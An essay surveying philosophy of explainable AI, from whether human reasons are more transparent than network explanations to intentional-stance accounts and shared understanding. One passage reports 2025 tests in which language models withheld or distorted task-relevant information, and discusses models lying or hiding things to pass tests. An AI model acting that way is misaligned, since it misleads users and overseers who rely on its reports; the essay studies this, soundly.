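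That last point is fair, and it suggests putting machines under similar checks. A bank can let applicants appeal against a network's refusals. But whoever hears the appeal needs something to examine. They can question an officer about the case, and there is no obvious equivalent for a network and its list of attributions. The reviewer also knows a lot about officers in general. According to *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, knowledge of social norms makes human decisions easier to understand even when the people making them cannot state their reasons. If a branch habitually turns down the self-employed, a colleague may recognise that habit in a refusal, even if the officer sincerely gives another reason.

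### Reasons that commit the person who gives them

Peters thinks Maclure concedes too much by seeming to accept that individuals, without their institutions, are as opaque as machines. Zerilli and colleagues present evidence that people are often wrong about their own motives. As Peters reads them, they conclude from this that human decisions are never more transparent than algorithmic ones. A few cases in which human decisions are more transparent would refute that conclusion.

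Peters looks for such cases in what people do after they have given a reason. Philosophers such as Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki hold that a statement like "I turned her down because she lacked experience" is regulative as well as a report on something that has already happened in the speaker's mind, meaning that it also commits the speaker to acting on it afterwards. Someone who claims to believe something is expected to affirm it when asked, deny the opposite, and act accordingly, and other people may object if that doesn't happen. This is part of what Zawidzki and others call mindshaping. People learn while growing up to match their actions to their words, which makes them easier to predict and to work with. So a reason that starts as an invention can become true of later decisions, although it still won't be what caused the original one.

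Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant for lack of experience and soon afterwards, with no new evidence, makes decisions that ignore experience. Her colleagues would accuse her of inconsistency rather than simply conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. Peters argues that this criticism would be hard to explain if giving a reason involved no commitment.

Choice blindness is offered as evidence that people are as opaque as machines, but Peters uses it to argue against that view. When experimenters later showed participants the same pairs of faces, those who had been fooled kept choosing the face they had given reasons for, not the one they had originally picked. Peters also cites an experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, who asked people to rate a policy statement and then misled some of them into thinking they had endorsed the opposite view. Many did not notice and defended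 a view they had never expressed. The shift in their attitudes was still present a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

A separate explainer such as LIME has no such effect, because it doesn't change the classifier it describes. Peters thinks designers have a reason to keep it that way. If the simple explanation controlled the classifier, the classifier would lose the complexity that presumably made it accurate, and the bank might as well use the simple rule.

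Peters illustrates the consequences with a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Suppose that age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated in the records, and that the system relies on ethnicity but the explainer reports that it relied on age. People who believe the explainer will still predict many outputs correctly, because age and ethnicity usually lead to the same prediction. They will be wrong about many prisoners for whom the two lead to different predictions, until a programmer finds the error. A parole officer who cites age might be just as wrong about what decided the present case, but having cited it gives the officer a reason to use age in the next one, and colleagues can complain if the officer doesn't.

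Peters adds that even the hidden part of a human decision may have sound origins. Doctors learn explicit rules and practise them until they become habits, and an experienced doctor may be sure of a decision after forgetting the reasons for it. A network finds its own correlations, and often nobody has examined them first. Peters admits that professional training can also turn prejudices into habits.

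Peters's argument is stronger than the evidence for it. The choice-blindness experiments show that people stick to a choice, but not that they apply their reason for it to new cases. A man who says he chose a photograph because he likes dark hair may pick it again without preferring dark-haired women in general. Peters also infers from the rarity of complaints about inconsistency that people mostly live up to the reasons they give. But a job applicant usually sees only one decision, so a biased recruiter can cite experience in one rejection and personality in the next, and may never have to reconcile the two.

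This does not refute Peters's claim, which is only that human explanations are sometimes better guides to later decisions, most likely in fields such as medicine and law where colleagues check one another. Peters knew of no study directly comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict decisions, and accepts that weakness of will can keep people from acting on their own reasons. The advantage is also limited to future decisions. If the officer refused an applicant out of dislike but gave another reason, that applicant got a false explanation, even if the officer follows the stated reason from then on. And if the stated reason was a bad one, following it could make later decisions worse.

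Peters thinks people trust reasons partly because they assume that whoever gives them will act on them. If a machine offers reasons in the same form, people may trust it because they falsely make the same assumption. Warning them could lead them to ignore a system that is usually right. Peters compares a single person with a single system and doesn't consider combinations of the two, which might fill part of the gap. For example, a bank that tells applicants they need £45,000 can make its network apply that figure. The bank has then made the commitment, and applicants can complain to it.

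### Language models and their own earlier words

Peters was writing about a classifier with a separate explainer. A language model can produce both the decision and the reason, and it takes the conversation so far as input when it generates text. Suppose a model refuses a loan, writes that irregular income was the problem, and then assesses a second applicant in the same conversation. The reason it gave for the first decision can affect the second, which is the kind of feedback Peters found missing. The worry about losing accuracy also does not directly apply, because the reason is an additional input to the network rather than a simpler rule that replaces it.

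This is still weaker than a person's commitment. An earlier reason may have little influence on what the model writes later, or the model may repeat the reason without applying it. The influence also normally ends with the conversation. If a bank assesses each applicant in a new conversation, yesterday's reason has no effect today unless someone stores it and supplies it again, whereas the loan officer and his colleagues can remember what he said. People also can't make a model consistent by embarrassing it, although developers can try to train it to be.

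Consistency matters because a good reason for each decision is not enough. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) illustrates this with an "endlessly inventive AI" that offers different principles to anyone who dislikes its first ones. An AI's justifications should also agree with one another and, as far as possible, rest on a small number of principles. A language model could give an excellent reason every time and still fail at this. Peters's argument therefore can't show that such models lack regulative reasons, but it does suggest measuring whether a stated reason changes what the model does in later cases to which it applies.

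### Justifying the decision instead

*Justifiability and AI* defends a different aim from the accounts discussed so far, which concern how a decision came about or how the next one will. It draws on a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. By its definition, a system is justifiable if people can come to understand why its decisions are correct, whether or not they know how it reached them.

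Some defenders of justifiability want it to replace transparency. They imagine a black box that makes recommendations and a second model that produces an argument for each one, without being meant to describe what the black box did. In one of their examples, the system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a man with late-stage cancer, partly because of his ethnic group. His ethnicity correlates with several relevant factors, including his preferences. If his doctor learned that the system had used his ethnicity, she still wouldn't know whether the advice was right, and she might reject it. The justification would instead be that chemotherapy would probably spoil his enjoyment of food, and that he sees little point in living without the meals he shares with his community. The doctor had overlooked this, but she can check it with him.

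The danger is that the second model could produce a plausible-sounding defence for any decision. Suppose a bank's system rejects black applicants with credit scores below 720 but white applicants only below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank used it for everyone, so each refusal looks fine by itself. Defenders of justifiability answer that auditors should compare justifications across many cases, which would reveal the inconsistency. They also argue that it is hard to defend a wrong decision without getting a fact or an inference wrong, and that an expert can notice such mistakes. That is plausible for a doctor but less so for a loan applicant, and the photocopier experiment suggests that people don't always look closely at reasons.

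Peters's point also applies to the appeal to audits. A justification protects the next applicant only if somebody makes sure that the system treats that applicant by the same standard. The doctor can do this herself, because she can adopt the reason and answer for it. A bank that automatically refuses thousands of people has nobody in her position unless it appoints someone. Justifications may also help people judge whether a decision is good, but they don't necessarily help anyone predict what the black box will do next.

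Hill's first premise, that opaque AI is no less transparent than people, is only partly true. Neither people nor opaque systems reliably report what produced a particular decision. But people can follow the reasons they give when they make later decisions, whereas a separate explainer cannot make a classifier follow the explainer's reasons. Even if the premise were true, it would not follow that we should demand the same of people and machines, because the right demand also depends on what the hidden process might do and how easily someone could inspect it. The principle that standards should depend on the stakes is more defensible. Hill could accept it, and it may well require more of a machine than of a loan officer.

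## Whether an opaque system can be understood as an agent

People know almost nothing about what happens in each other's brains, but they get along by assuming that others have beliefs and desires and mostly act on them. If the same assumption worked for a neural network, its opacity might matter much less. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, partly because they have three different questions in mind: whether treating a system as an agent helps to predict it, whether it really has the beliefs and desires ascribed to it, and whether people can relate to it as they relate to each other. The answers can differ, as with a chess program that is easy to predict if one thinks of it as a player but that few people would think of as a colleague.

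### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Besides the intentional and design stances, Dennett described a physical stance. Applying it to a chess computer means using the laws of physics to work out how electrons will flow through its circuits after someone presses a key. In principle this works for anything, but it takes far too long. The design stance ignores the physics and considers what the parts are for, as people do when they look at a diagram of a chainsaw instead of calculating how its atoms will move. For the chess computer, it means following millions of lines of code, which is still impractical during a game.

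Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a chess computer treats it as a rational agent that wants to win, knows the rules, and knows where the pieces are. A competent opponent can list the 20 or 30 legal moves, rank them from best to worst, and expect the computer to choose one of the top four or so. This prediction is rough but takes little effort. The opponent can also explain a move afterwards, for example by saying that the computer moved its knight because that was the best move available, given the risks and gains of the others. Anyone who knows chess can then judge whether that was a good reason. Dennett counts anything that people can usefully predict in this way, and in enough detail, as an intentional system.

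### Explaining a parole score by beliefs

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), Zerilli uses the intentional stance to defend explanations that leave out most of what a network does. Zerilli and colleagues had already argued that a machine doing a human's job should meet the human's standard of explanation, and the defence relies partly on that view. But Zerilli also gives independent reasons to think that an explanation is often enough to assess a decision if it has belief-desire form, or something close to it, and tracks the system's behaviour. An explanation tracks behaviour if people can use it to predict outputs much better than chance, even for inputs the system has never received.

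The belief-desire form keeps an explanation short enough to use. If a council bans tall buildings, residents would learn more from hearing that the council wanted to protect the area's parks and believed the ban was necessary than from seeing scans of the councillors' brains during the vote. Tracking provides a check on such an explanation. If the stated considerations produced the decision, someone who knew them should have been able to predict it. Prediction isn't enough by itself, because a person could run an exact copy of a system and predict every output without knowing why any occurred. Zerilli adds that a good explanation lets someone who knows about sentencing or lending judge whether a decision was right, but doesn't make it right.

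The main example is a network that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend if they get parole. It takes 80 inputs, such as age and number of arrests, and passes them through three layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. The inputs work like beliefs about the prisoner, and the generalisations the network has learned from past offenders work like standing beliefs. Suppose it has learned that prisoners are high risk if they are older than 21 and their offence scores above 8 on a 1-to-10 scale of seriousness, and low risk otherwise. An 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 meets neither condition, so anyone who knows the rule will predict a low risk score.

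Zerilli also imagines a rule that treats many past episodes as a sign of high risk, and another that treats good behaviour as a sign of low risk. The 18-year-old in the example is a well-behaved first offender, so all three rules agree. For a well-behaved first offender aged 30 with a category 9 offence, the first rule would give a high score and the other two a low one. To predict this prisoner's score, people would need to know how the network weighs the rules against each other, which is much harder to put into words. Zerilli admits that the example is simplistic but thinks it is realistic enough, citing a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of an American risk tool with 137 variables. Zerilli says the study showed that a prisoner's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict what the tool would do. Dressel and Farid actually found that these two facts predicted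 reoffending about as accurately as the tool did. That doesn't show that they predict the tool's output, because two equally accurate methods can give different predictions for many individual prisoners.

An example from image recognition supports the argument better. Researchers deliberately trained a network on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They then used LIME to show that the network relied on the snow to tell them apart. The network can be described as believing that snow means wolf. This explanation is short, lets people predict that the network will mistake a husky in snow for a wolf, and shows that the network had a bad reason even when its answer was right.

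### Proxies and hidden motives

Tracking is a weaker check than it first appears. Zerilli considers a model that uses age and criminal history, which correlate with race, but not race itself. Zerilli says an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. This fits badly with another example in the paper, where a prisoner learns that a tool associates Hispanic heritage with crime and can therefore challenge its decision in court. If an acceptable explanation can cite race when the model used age, the prisoner's lawyer can't tell from the explanation whether the tool used race at all. As in Peters's parole example, the mistake would show up only with prisoners whose race and age pointed to different scores.

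Zerilli proposes that a machine's explanations should track its behaviour at least as well as human explanations track human behaviour. It may be impossible to measure the human standard, but Zerilli sees no reason to expect machines to do worse, because they are probably no more complex than brains and are too simple to have deceptive motives. A parole officer might release a prisoner because of a secret connection between them, and colleagues who knew only the officer's views about reoffending would predict the wrong decision. A scoring network has no such motives, so people can safely assume that it will act on its beliefs.

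That assumption still seems right for the systems the paper was about, which learn from labelled examples and then return a score or a category. It is no longer safe for language models. In tests that OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research published in 2025, several leading models sometimes withheld or distorted information that mattered to their task. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), treat lying as a serious explanation for some of the inconsistencies in what models say. The intentional stance is still useful, since anyone who says that a model hid something to pass a test is taking that stance. But people are now in the same position as the parole officer's colleagues, and can no longer infer a model's goals from its official purpose or from what it says about them.

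Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need more than an account of a system's beliefs. A medical system might find in a hospital's records that patients with asthma are more likely to recover from pneumonia. This could be because doctors treat them more aggressively. A doctor who knew only what the system "believed" might conclude that asthmatic patients needed less care.

### Whether a false simplification can explain

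A belief-desire account of a network is false in its details, and so is the weighted sum that LIME produces. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that explanations in the scientific sense have to be true. Otherwise the old theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, would count as an explanation of fire. A true explanation of a deep network's decision would have to show how the network arrived at it, and Páez thinks people can't work this out even from the weights and the training data. If so, a simplified model does not explain the decision, however convincing it is.

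Will Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) argues that people can understand an opaque system through post-hoc explanations, just as scientists gain real understanding from idealised models that misrepresent their subjects. This is a reply to critics who say that an explainer such as LIME offers only a rationalisation, because its simplified model works quite differently from the network it describes.

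Páez and Fleisher disagree mainly about what to call an explanation. Both would let an engineer learn from a simple model of a complicated network. Páez wants researchers to aim for understanding instead of explanation because understanding does not require the whole truth. Some philosophers think only the central claims have to be true. Others, such as Catherine Elgin, go further and hold that scientists need what she calls "felicitous falsehoods". Páez adopts Elgin's idea and argues that people need approximate models to understand an opaque system's decisions.

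A false simplification can be harmless if people know when its errors are small. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. It treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. Chemists know this is false, but they also know that the error is small at ordinary pressures and grows as a gas gets close to turning into a liquid. People who rely on a simplified account of a network seldom know this much about the account's errors. If a rule correctly predicts nine parole scores in ten, its average accuracy looks good, but a prisoner still needs to know whether it is right about his score.

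### Looking for beliefs inside the machine

On Dennett's definition, whether a system has beliefs depends on how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) treats successful prediction as evidence of agency rather than as what makes something an agent. If people can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists. The claim that a system is an agent is then a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

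One objection is that an AI system can't be an agent because its algorithm produces all its behavior. List replies that neurons produce people's behavior, and yet it is still correct to say that someone raised an arm because they intended to vote yes. On this account, the intention caused the action if the person would not have raised the arm without it, and would also have raised the arm with it in other, similar circumstances. The exact pattern of firing neurons is usually too specific to be a cause in this sense, because the arm would also have gone up with a slightly different pattern. For a loan network, one would look for a state that worked like a belief that the applicant will default. If refusals across many applications depended on that state, it would be reasonable to cite it as the cause. If they depended only on the fine details of the computation, there would be no such belief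 to cite.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes working out a system's beliefs and desires from its computations. This is a version of what philosophers in the 1970s called radical interpretation. David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from those facts what Karl believed, wanted and meant. In Donald Davidson's version, the interpreter could use only behaviour. Nobody knows enough about a living brain to carry out Lewis's project for a real person. But researchers can record nearly everything that happens inside a neural network, including its weights, its activity at each step, and how it responds to changed inputs.

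Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to understand it. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system could be representing either that it should kill humans or that it should not. The system's attitude to a statement also matters. A bank's model might represent that lenders often refuse people from a certain group, which would be fairly harmless as a belief but alarming as a goal.

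The long-term aim is to build a second system that keeps a "thought log" of the opaque one. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square would win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. A better log would also show which states led to which, and so give the program's reasons. Chalmers mainly has researchers in mind, but suggests that a log of reasons could help the public too. A refused applicant could learn from it whether the bank's model had really acted on their irregular income.

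To fill in such a log, researchers need to know what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Philosophers usually appeal to what the state carries information about, or to how the system uses it. A 2023 experiment provided evidence of both kinds. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. When the researchers changed the activity for one square from black to white, the model made moves that suited the altered board. It did just as well in games with an opening move that they had left out of its training, so it was not simply repeating memorised games.

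Othello is an easy case because researchers know what is on every square and can train the probes on the right answers. They have no such answers for what a language model believes about a loan applicant, let alone for what it wants. Other methods also have limits. Researchers altered one model so that it located the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when completing a sentence that called for a tower in Rome, so it hadn't acquired the belief as a person would. In 2024 Anthropic used a method to find millions of features inside its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. This method mostly finds concepts, and researchers can't tell from a list of concepts what the model believes about them. As of early 2025, Chalmers knew of no broad and reliable technique for thought logging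 and expected the work to take decades.

Some philosophers deny that a machine can have beliefs without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using such terms more broadly, so that a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70 whether or not it has a mind. This makes it easier to say that a machine has goals, but it also means a successful thought log would not show that the machine has a mind.

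### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence, including the Othello experiment, that language models represent the world. They are less sure that models act in the organised way that beliefs and desires require. Coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, are the best evidence that some do. They split a task into parts, edit many files, run tests, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a test has failed and wants to fix the program. But the agent gets its goals from a user's instructions, and it usually doesn't remember previous sessions, although some products now store notes between them. It is also unclear which goals take priority when its training and instructions conflict.

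Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious objection. Slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, which is odd if it is pursuing a settled goal. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own goals, such as winning at chess in one and writing a poem in another. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and tell different people different things because it doesn't always say what it believes. Models could have beliefs on either account, but neither makes them easy to understand. People can't rely on what a model says if it doesn't always say what it believes. And if each conversation produces a separate agent, they can't rely on what they learned in earlier conversations, the way the loan officer's colleagues can rely on having known him for years.

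Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that language models have minds much like ours. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. Something that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and is a full cognitive agent. They claim that these steps are reasonable unless there is strong evidence against them, not that they are necessary. They don't count bizarre mistakes as such evidence, because small children also make things up and nobody concludes that they have no minds.

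Cappelen and Dever think people can find out what a model thinks without looking inside it. If Alex says she is going to get some pizza, people can predict what she will bring back from the kitchen without scanning her brain. Cappelen and Dever also doubt that looking inside a model would reveal what it thinks. When researchers find an image that strongly activates part of a network and call it a dog's snout, the label comes from the researchers. If neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't mean the person was thinking about Argentina. This is a good reason not to trust labels based on appearance alone. It is less persuasive against the Othello experiment, in which changing a labeled state affected the model's moves as expected if the label was correct.

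Cappelen and Dever, unlike Dennett, think that models really are agents and that this is why it helps to treat them as agents. Most of their argument depends on its first step, which sceptics dispute. It may be hard to tell a system that understands a question from one that only produces the text an understanding person would have written. Inferring understanding from what someone says or writes is safer with other people, because they are built much like the person making the inference.

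Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's answers have no literal meaning. On their view, words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions, and language models have no such intentions. In their example, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment for an animal and says that a bat is stuck in the window. Everyone else can see the equipment and assumes that she means it. Yet what she said seems false, which suggests that her intention determined the meaning. If a model produced the same sentence, there would be no fact about which kind of bat it meant.

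Other philosophers reply that words can get their meaning from a community. Someone who has read only one false statement about the mathematician Peano can still use the name to refer to him, and a model trained on human writing might do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that even borrowing a name this way requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, so when they use it for the pet, they aren't referring to the mathematician.

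Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models intend to communicate, partly because they say a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text concerns animals or sport. This is true only at the start of the computation. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network updates the numbers for a word using the words before it, so "bat" can end up with a different representation after "cricket" than after "cave". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue, more broadly, that training teaches models to predict pieces of text, so anything they intend would be about text and not about bats. Goldstein and Levinstein respond that representing the world may be a good way to predict text about it. For example, understanding some physics would help a model continue a physics textbook. This seems right, but a model could represent bats without intending to tell anyone about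 them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn true things from language models. They compare a model's output to an ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence. Readers supply what they call an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Whether a model means what it writes matters less for explainable AI than it might seem. Suppose a model refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's income was irregular. Even if the model meant nothing by this, the applicant can learn from it as long as such sentences usually accompany refusals that depended on irregular income. The sentence could also be false even if the model meant it, so in both cases somebody has to check whether the stated reason matches what produced the refusal.

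### What treating a machine as an agent leaves out

Even if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour well and the system really has beliefs, people may not understand it as they understand each other. The stance predicts behaviour by assuming that the system acts sensibly, so it is least useful for predicting mistakes. Someone who expects a chess computer to play well won't foresee a blunder. Someone who assumed that the network recognised wolves by their looks would not have expected it to mistake a husky in snow for a wolf, even though the belief that snow means wolf is easy to state. People can often foresee one another's mistakes because they make similar ones. A loan officer's colleagues, for example, know that anyone may misread a file at the end of a long day. Cappelen and Dever themselves say that language models may reason badly where people reason well, and the other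 way round, so people's own mistakes may be a poor guide to a model's.

Models may also use concepts that people lack. Cappelen and Dever discuss an attempt to have GPT-4 describe what individual units in an older language model respond to. GPT-4 tentatively described one unit as having to do with truth, skin or sun. The unit may respond to several familiar things, or to something for which people have no word. If a loan network relied on a category like that, an explanation in terms of income and debt could only approximate the reason for its decision. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people could look for the closest human concept or learn the new one by working with the system, but learning it would be a lot to ask of someone who only wants to know why they were refused a loan.

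Developers might be able to avoid some of these problems by building systems that people can understand as agents, and List suggests that the demand for explainable AI is itself a reason to do so. Such systems would have stable states that worked like beliefs and goals, and their actions would depend on those states in a regular way. This would also make it easier to answer the contrastive questions that people tend to ask, such as why a self-driving car crossed a junction instead of stopping. One could answer by saying what the car took the situation to be and what it was trying to achieve. That would help people predict a system and judge its reasons, but the proposal is for future designs and doesn't make the networks that banks already use any easier to understand.

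Cappelen and Dever want people to go further and deal with ChatGPT as they deal with other agents. Dennett had warned that AI systems could become "counterfeit people" who manipulate the public, and considered using watermarks to identify them. Cappelen and Dever reply that societies control manipulative humans by setting up institutions that give them reasons to behave well, not by marking them. This might work for a machine, but only if such institutions affect its motives roughly as they affect human motives. A machine could have beliefs and goals and still not respond that way.

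People can also understand someone's beliefs and desires without being able to work with that person. A chess player may understand an opponent very well, but the opponent is trying to win. Colleagues sharing a task have to agree on what they are doing, and they need a way to notice and fix it when they no longer agree.

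## How shared understanding differs from explanation

Suppose Ana and Ben are carrying a wardrobe up a narrow staircase. Ana goes first, walking backwards, and Ben pushes from below. At the turn she says "left". Ben swings his end to his own left, which is her right, and the wardrobe jams against the wall. "Sorry, your right," she says. He swings it back and they carry on. From then on she gives directions from his point of view, although neither proposed this.

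Ana could tell from Ben's mistake that he had taken "left" to mean his own left, and once the wardrobe cleared the corner, both knew that they agreed on the word well enough to go on. If a neighbour later asks about the scratch on the wall, Ben can explain the misunderstanding. The neighbour may then fully understand how the scratch happened without having any arrangement with Ana about what "left" means. Explainable AI mostly aims at explanations of this kind, which pass information one way about something that has already happened.

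If a robot took Ben's place, it might stop at the turn and show on its screen that a sensor had detected a wall four centimetres away. That may be a faithful explanation, and Ana could use it to predict that the robot would stop near other walls. But if the robot couldn't connect "sorry, your right" with the movement it had just made, she would have to work out the rest alone. Many good removal men can't explain how they get a piano round a corner, and a robot that swung its end back and interpreted her next directions accordingly would be a better replacement for Ben even if it had no screen.

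In *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI*, Koch and Fortes Rey (2020) quote a definition of collaboration as a "continued attempt to construct and maintain a shared conception of a problem". They observe that explainable AI usually deals with how a system reached its output. For example, an online shop might explain a suggestion by listing the customer's earlier purchases. They would like it to also show how the product fits what the customer is looking for now. That is closer to a shared conception of the problem, but the information still goes only from the shop to the customer. A customer who was only buying a present for her uncle also needs a way to tell the shop so.

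### How people establish that they have understood

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and know they share. Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that every joint activity depends on it. Two pianists performing a Mozart duet, for example, must play the same piece and keep time with each other, so they have to update their common ground from moment to moment. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding.

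In a recorded conversation that Clark and Brennan use as an example, Alan tried to ask Barbara whether she and her husband had a car, but stumbled over the last words. She said "have a car?", he said "yeah", and she answered no. According to Clark and Brennan, when Alan finished saying his question he had only presented it, and had not yet succeeded in asking it. A contribution to a conversation also needs an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood. Here that phase ended when Barbara began to answer.

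People want positive evidence that they have been understood, not just an absence of complaints. A listener can nod, say "uh huh", or simply keep paying attention. Often the best evidence is a relevant next turn, such as an answer to a question. An answer shows that the question was understood while moving on to something new. This prevents an infinite regress in which every "I understand" needs its own confirmation and no conversation can end.

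For shared understanding, both people only need to believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. They also try to keep their combined effort low, and saying something rough and then repairing it often takes less work than planning a perfect sentence. Ana's "left" was a poor instruction, but it took her one word to say and three to repair.

A printed explanation can't be adjusted when its reader misunderstands it. Suppose a refusal letter says that debt accounted for 7 of the 20 points by which an applicant fell short. She thinks "debt" means her monthly repayments, but the network's input was the total she owed. The bank hasn't found out how she understood the letter. A clerk would notice the mistake as soon as she mentioned that she had just arranged to pay smaller instalments. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych measured the effect of such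 monitoring in a 2004 experiment in which one person directed another in building Lego models. Pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could.

### What it takes to act together

Two people can understand each other's words and still not be partners. In Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman gives five conditions that are together enough for two people to share an intention, such as travelling to Boston together:

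1. Each intends that the two of them make the trip.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. Throwing the other person into the boot of a car doesn't count.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, and that each respond to what the other does.
4. Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All this is largely out in the open, so that each can know it about the other.

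The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates the third condition with two people who both intend to paint a house together, but one intends to paint it all green and the other all purple. They don't yet share an intention to paint it.

Bratman argues that people carrying a wardrobe can meet these conditions without complicated conscious thought. They may consciously think only that they are doing this together. The rest can consist of dispositions, such as helping when the other struggles, or being annoyed with oneself for failing to. He also presents the conditions as sufficient, not necessary, and allows that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same function. Both points leave some room for machines to share intentions with people. In particular, if much of a shared intention consists of what partners would do in various circumstances, people can test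 for it.

Engineers had already borrowed from an earlier version of the theory. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, concluded from it that collaborators must detect changes in each other's actions and intentions, sometimes act only to support each other, and keep adjusting their plans to fit together. Hoffman doubted that anyone can intend another person's actions. Bratman's answer depends on the fourth condition. A traveller can intend that she and her companion both go if she has good reason to expect her companion to keep the intention as long as she does.

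Commitments also help partners to plan. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, points out that an intention preserves an earlier decision, so other people can plan around it. If Ben says he will come at ten, Ana can book the van for half past. People also come under social pressure to do what they have announced, much as Peters says they do after giving a reason. Bridewell wants machines to have states that work like intentions, and suggests that people would then expect a robot that meets a door it can't open to look for another route, a tool or help.

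Philosophers disagree about whether partners must also owe each other something. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together are jointly committed, and that nobody may withdraw unless the others agree. Some philosophers find this too strict. The psychologist Michael Tomasello's theory of shared intentionality, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents it, includes a similar commitment. Partners have a joint goal, know together that they share it, take separate roles, and attend to the same things from their own perspectives. One may ask "Want to?" and the other answer "Sure", after which each may rebuke the other for doing the job badly or keeping more than a fair share of the proceeds. Tomasello believes that only humans collaborate this way, but other researchers argue that chimpanzees and orangutans may too.

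Bratman thinks obligations are common when people act together, but not essential. He imagines a string quartet whose members have been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they owe each other nothing. They can still play together. If he is wrong and acting together always involves obligations, a machine that can't owe anybody anything could never be a partner, however well it adjusted to people.

Applied to machines, the theories give roughly these results:

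| Condition | Classifier with a printed explanation | Conversational agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides give evidence of how they understood each other | No | Yes, within the conversation |
| They can repair misunderstandings | Only through staff | Often, if someone notices |
| Both intend to do the task together | No | Disputed |
| Their plans fit, and each adjusts to the other | No | Partly, if the agent can follow the task |
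| Each continues only if the other does | No | Uncertain |
| The intentions are out in the open | No | Hard for the user to check |
| Each can hold the other to account | No, but applicants may complain to the bank | Users can object, but it is unclear what the agent could owe them |

The classifier falls short of shared understanding in almost every respect because it has no task in common with the applicant. It computes a score, and then the bank deals with her. Its explanation can still help the applicant and a loan officer understand each other, because they can look at the same list of attributions and argue about it.

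A conversational agent does better on grounding than on commitment. It can answer a question about the word "debt", and its answer gives the applicant some evidence of how it interpreted her. It is harder to judge whether the agent continues only if its user does. A chatbot stops when its user stops writing, but stopping alone doesn't show commitment, since a vending machine also stops when nobody puts in coins. And a coding agent may carry on with a task that its user no longer wants, because she hasn't told it that she changed her mind.

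### Explaining as something both sides do

If conversation makes the difference, developers could make explanation a joint activity, in which the person receiving the explanation helps shape it. Katharina Rohlfing, Philipp Cimiano and their colleagues propose this in a framework that Paderborn University describes. Rohlfing says that someone whose job application was rejected by an algorithm usually wants to know how the system treated her qualifications, not how machine learning works. She may not know exactly what to ask until she has heard a first answer.

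The framework relies on two ideas from research on child development, monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means observing and evaluating the other person's reactions. Scaffolding means giving prompts and guidance, and breaking a problem into steps the learner can manage. A system might first tell the rejected applicant that she received little credit for experience. If she replied that she had ten years of it, the system could check whether her form listed those years, and then explain which kinds of experience counted. The applicant would be monitoring too, since her reply reveals the misunderstanding.

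To do this, the system needs some representation of what she knows and wants. The ability to attribute such mental states to others is called theory of mind. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024) uses invented stories about future AI agents to explore a mutual version. In this version, the person also understands what the agent knows about them, the agent represents how the person pictures it, and both can update their models as they interact. For example, an applicant may believe that the bank's chatbot can reverse a refusal. A chatbot that represented only her finances would miss this belief, and might help her argue a case it had no power to decide.

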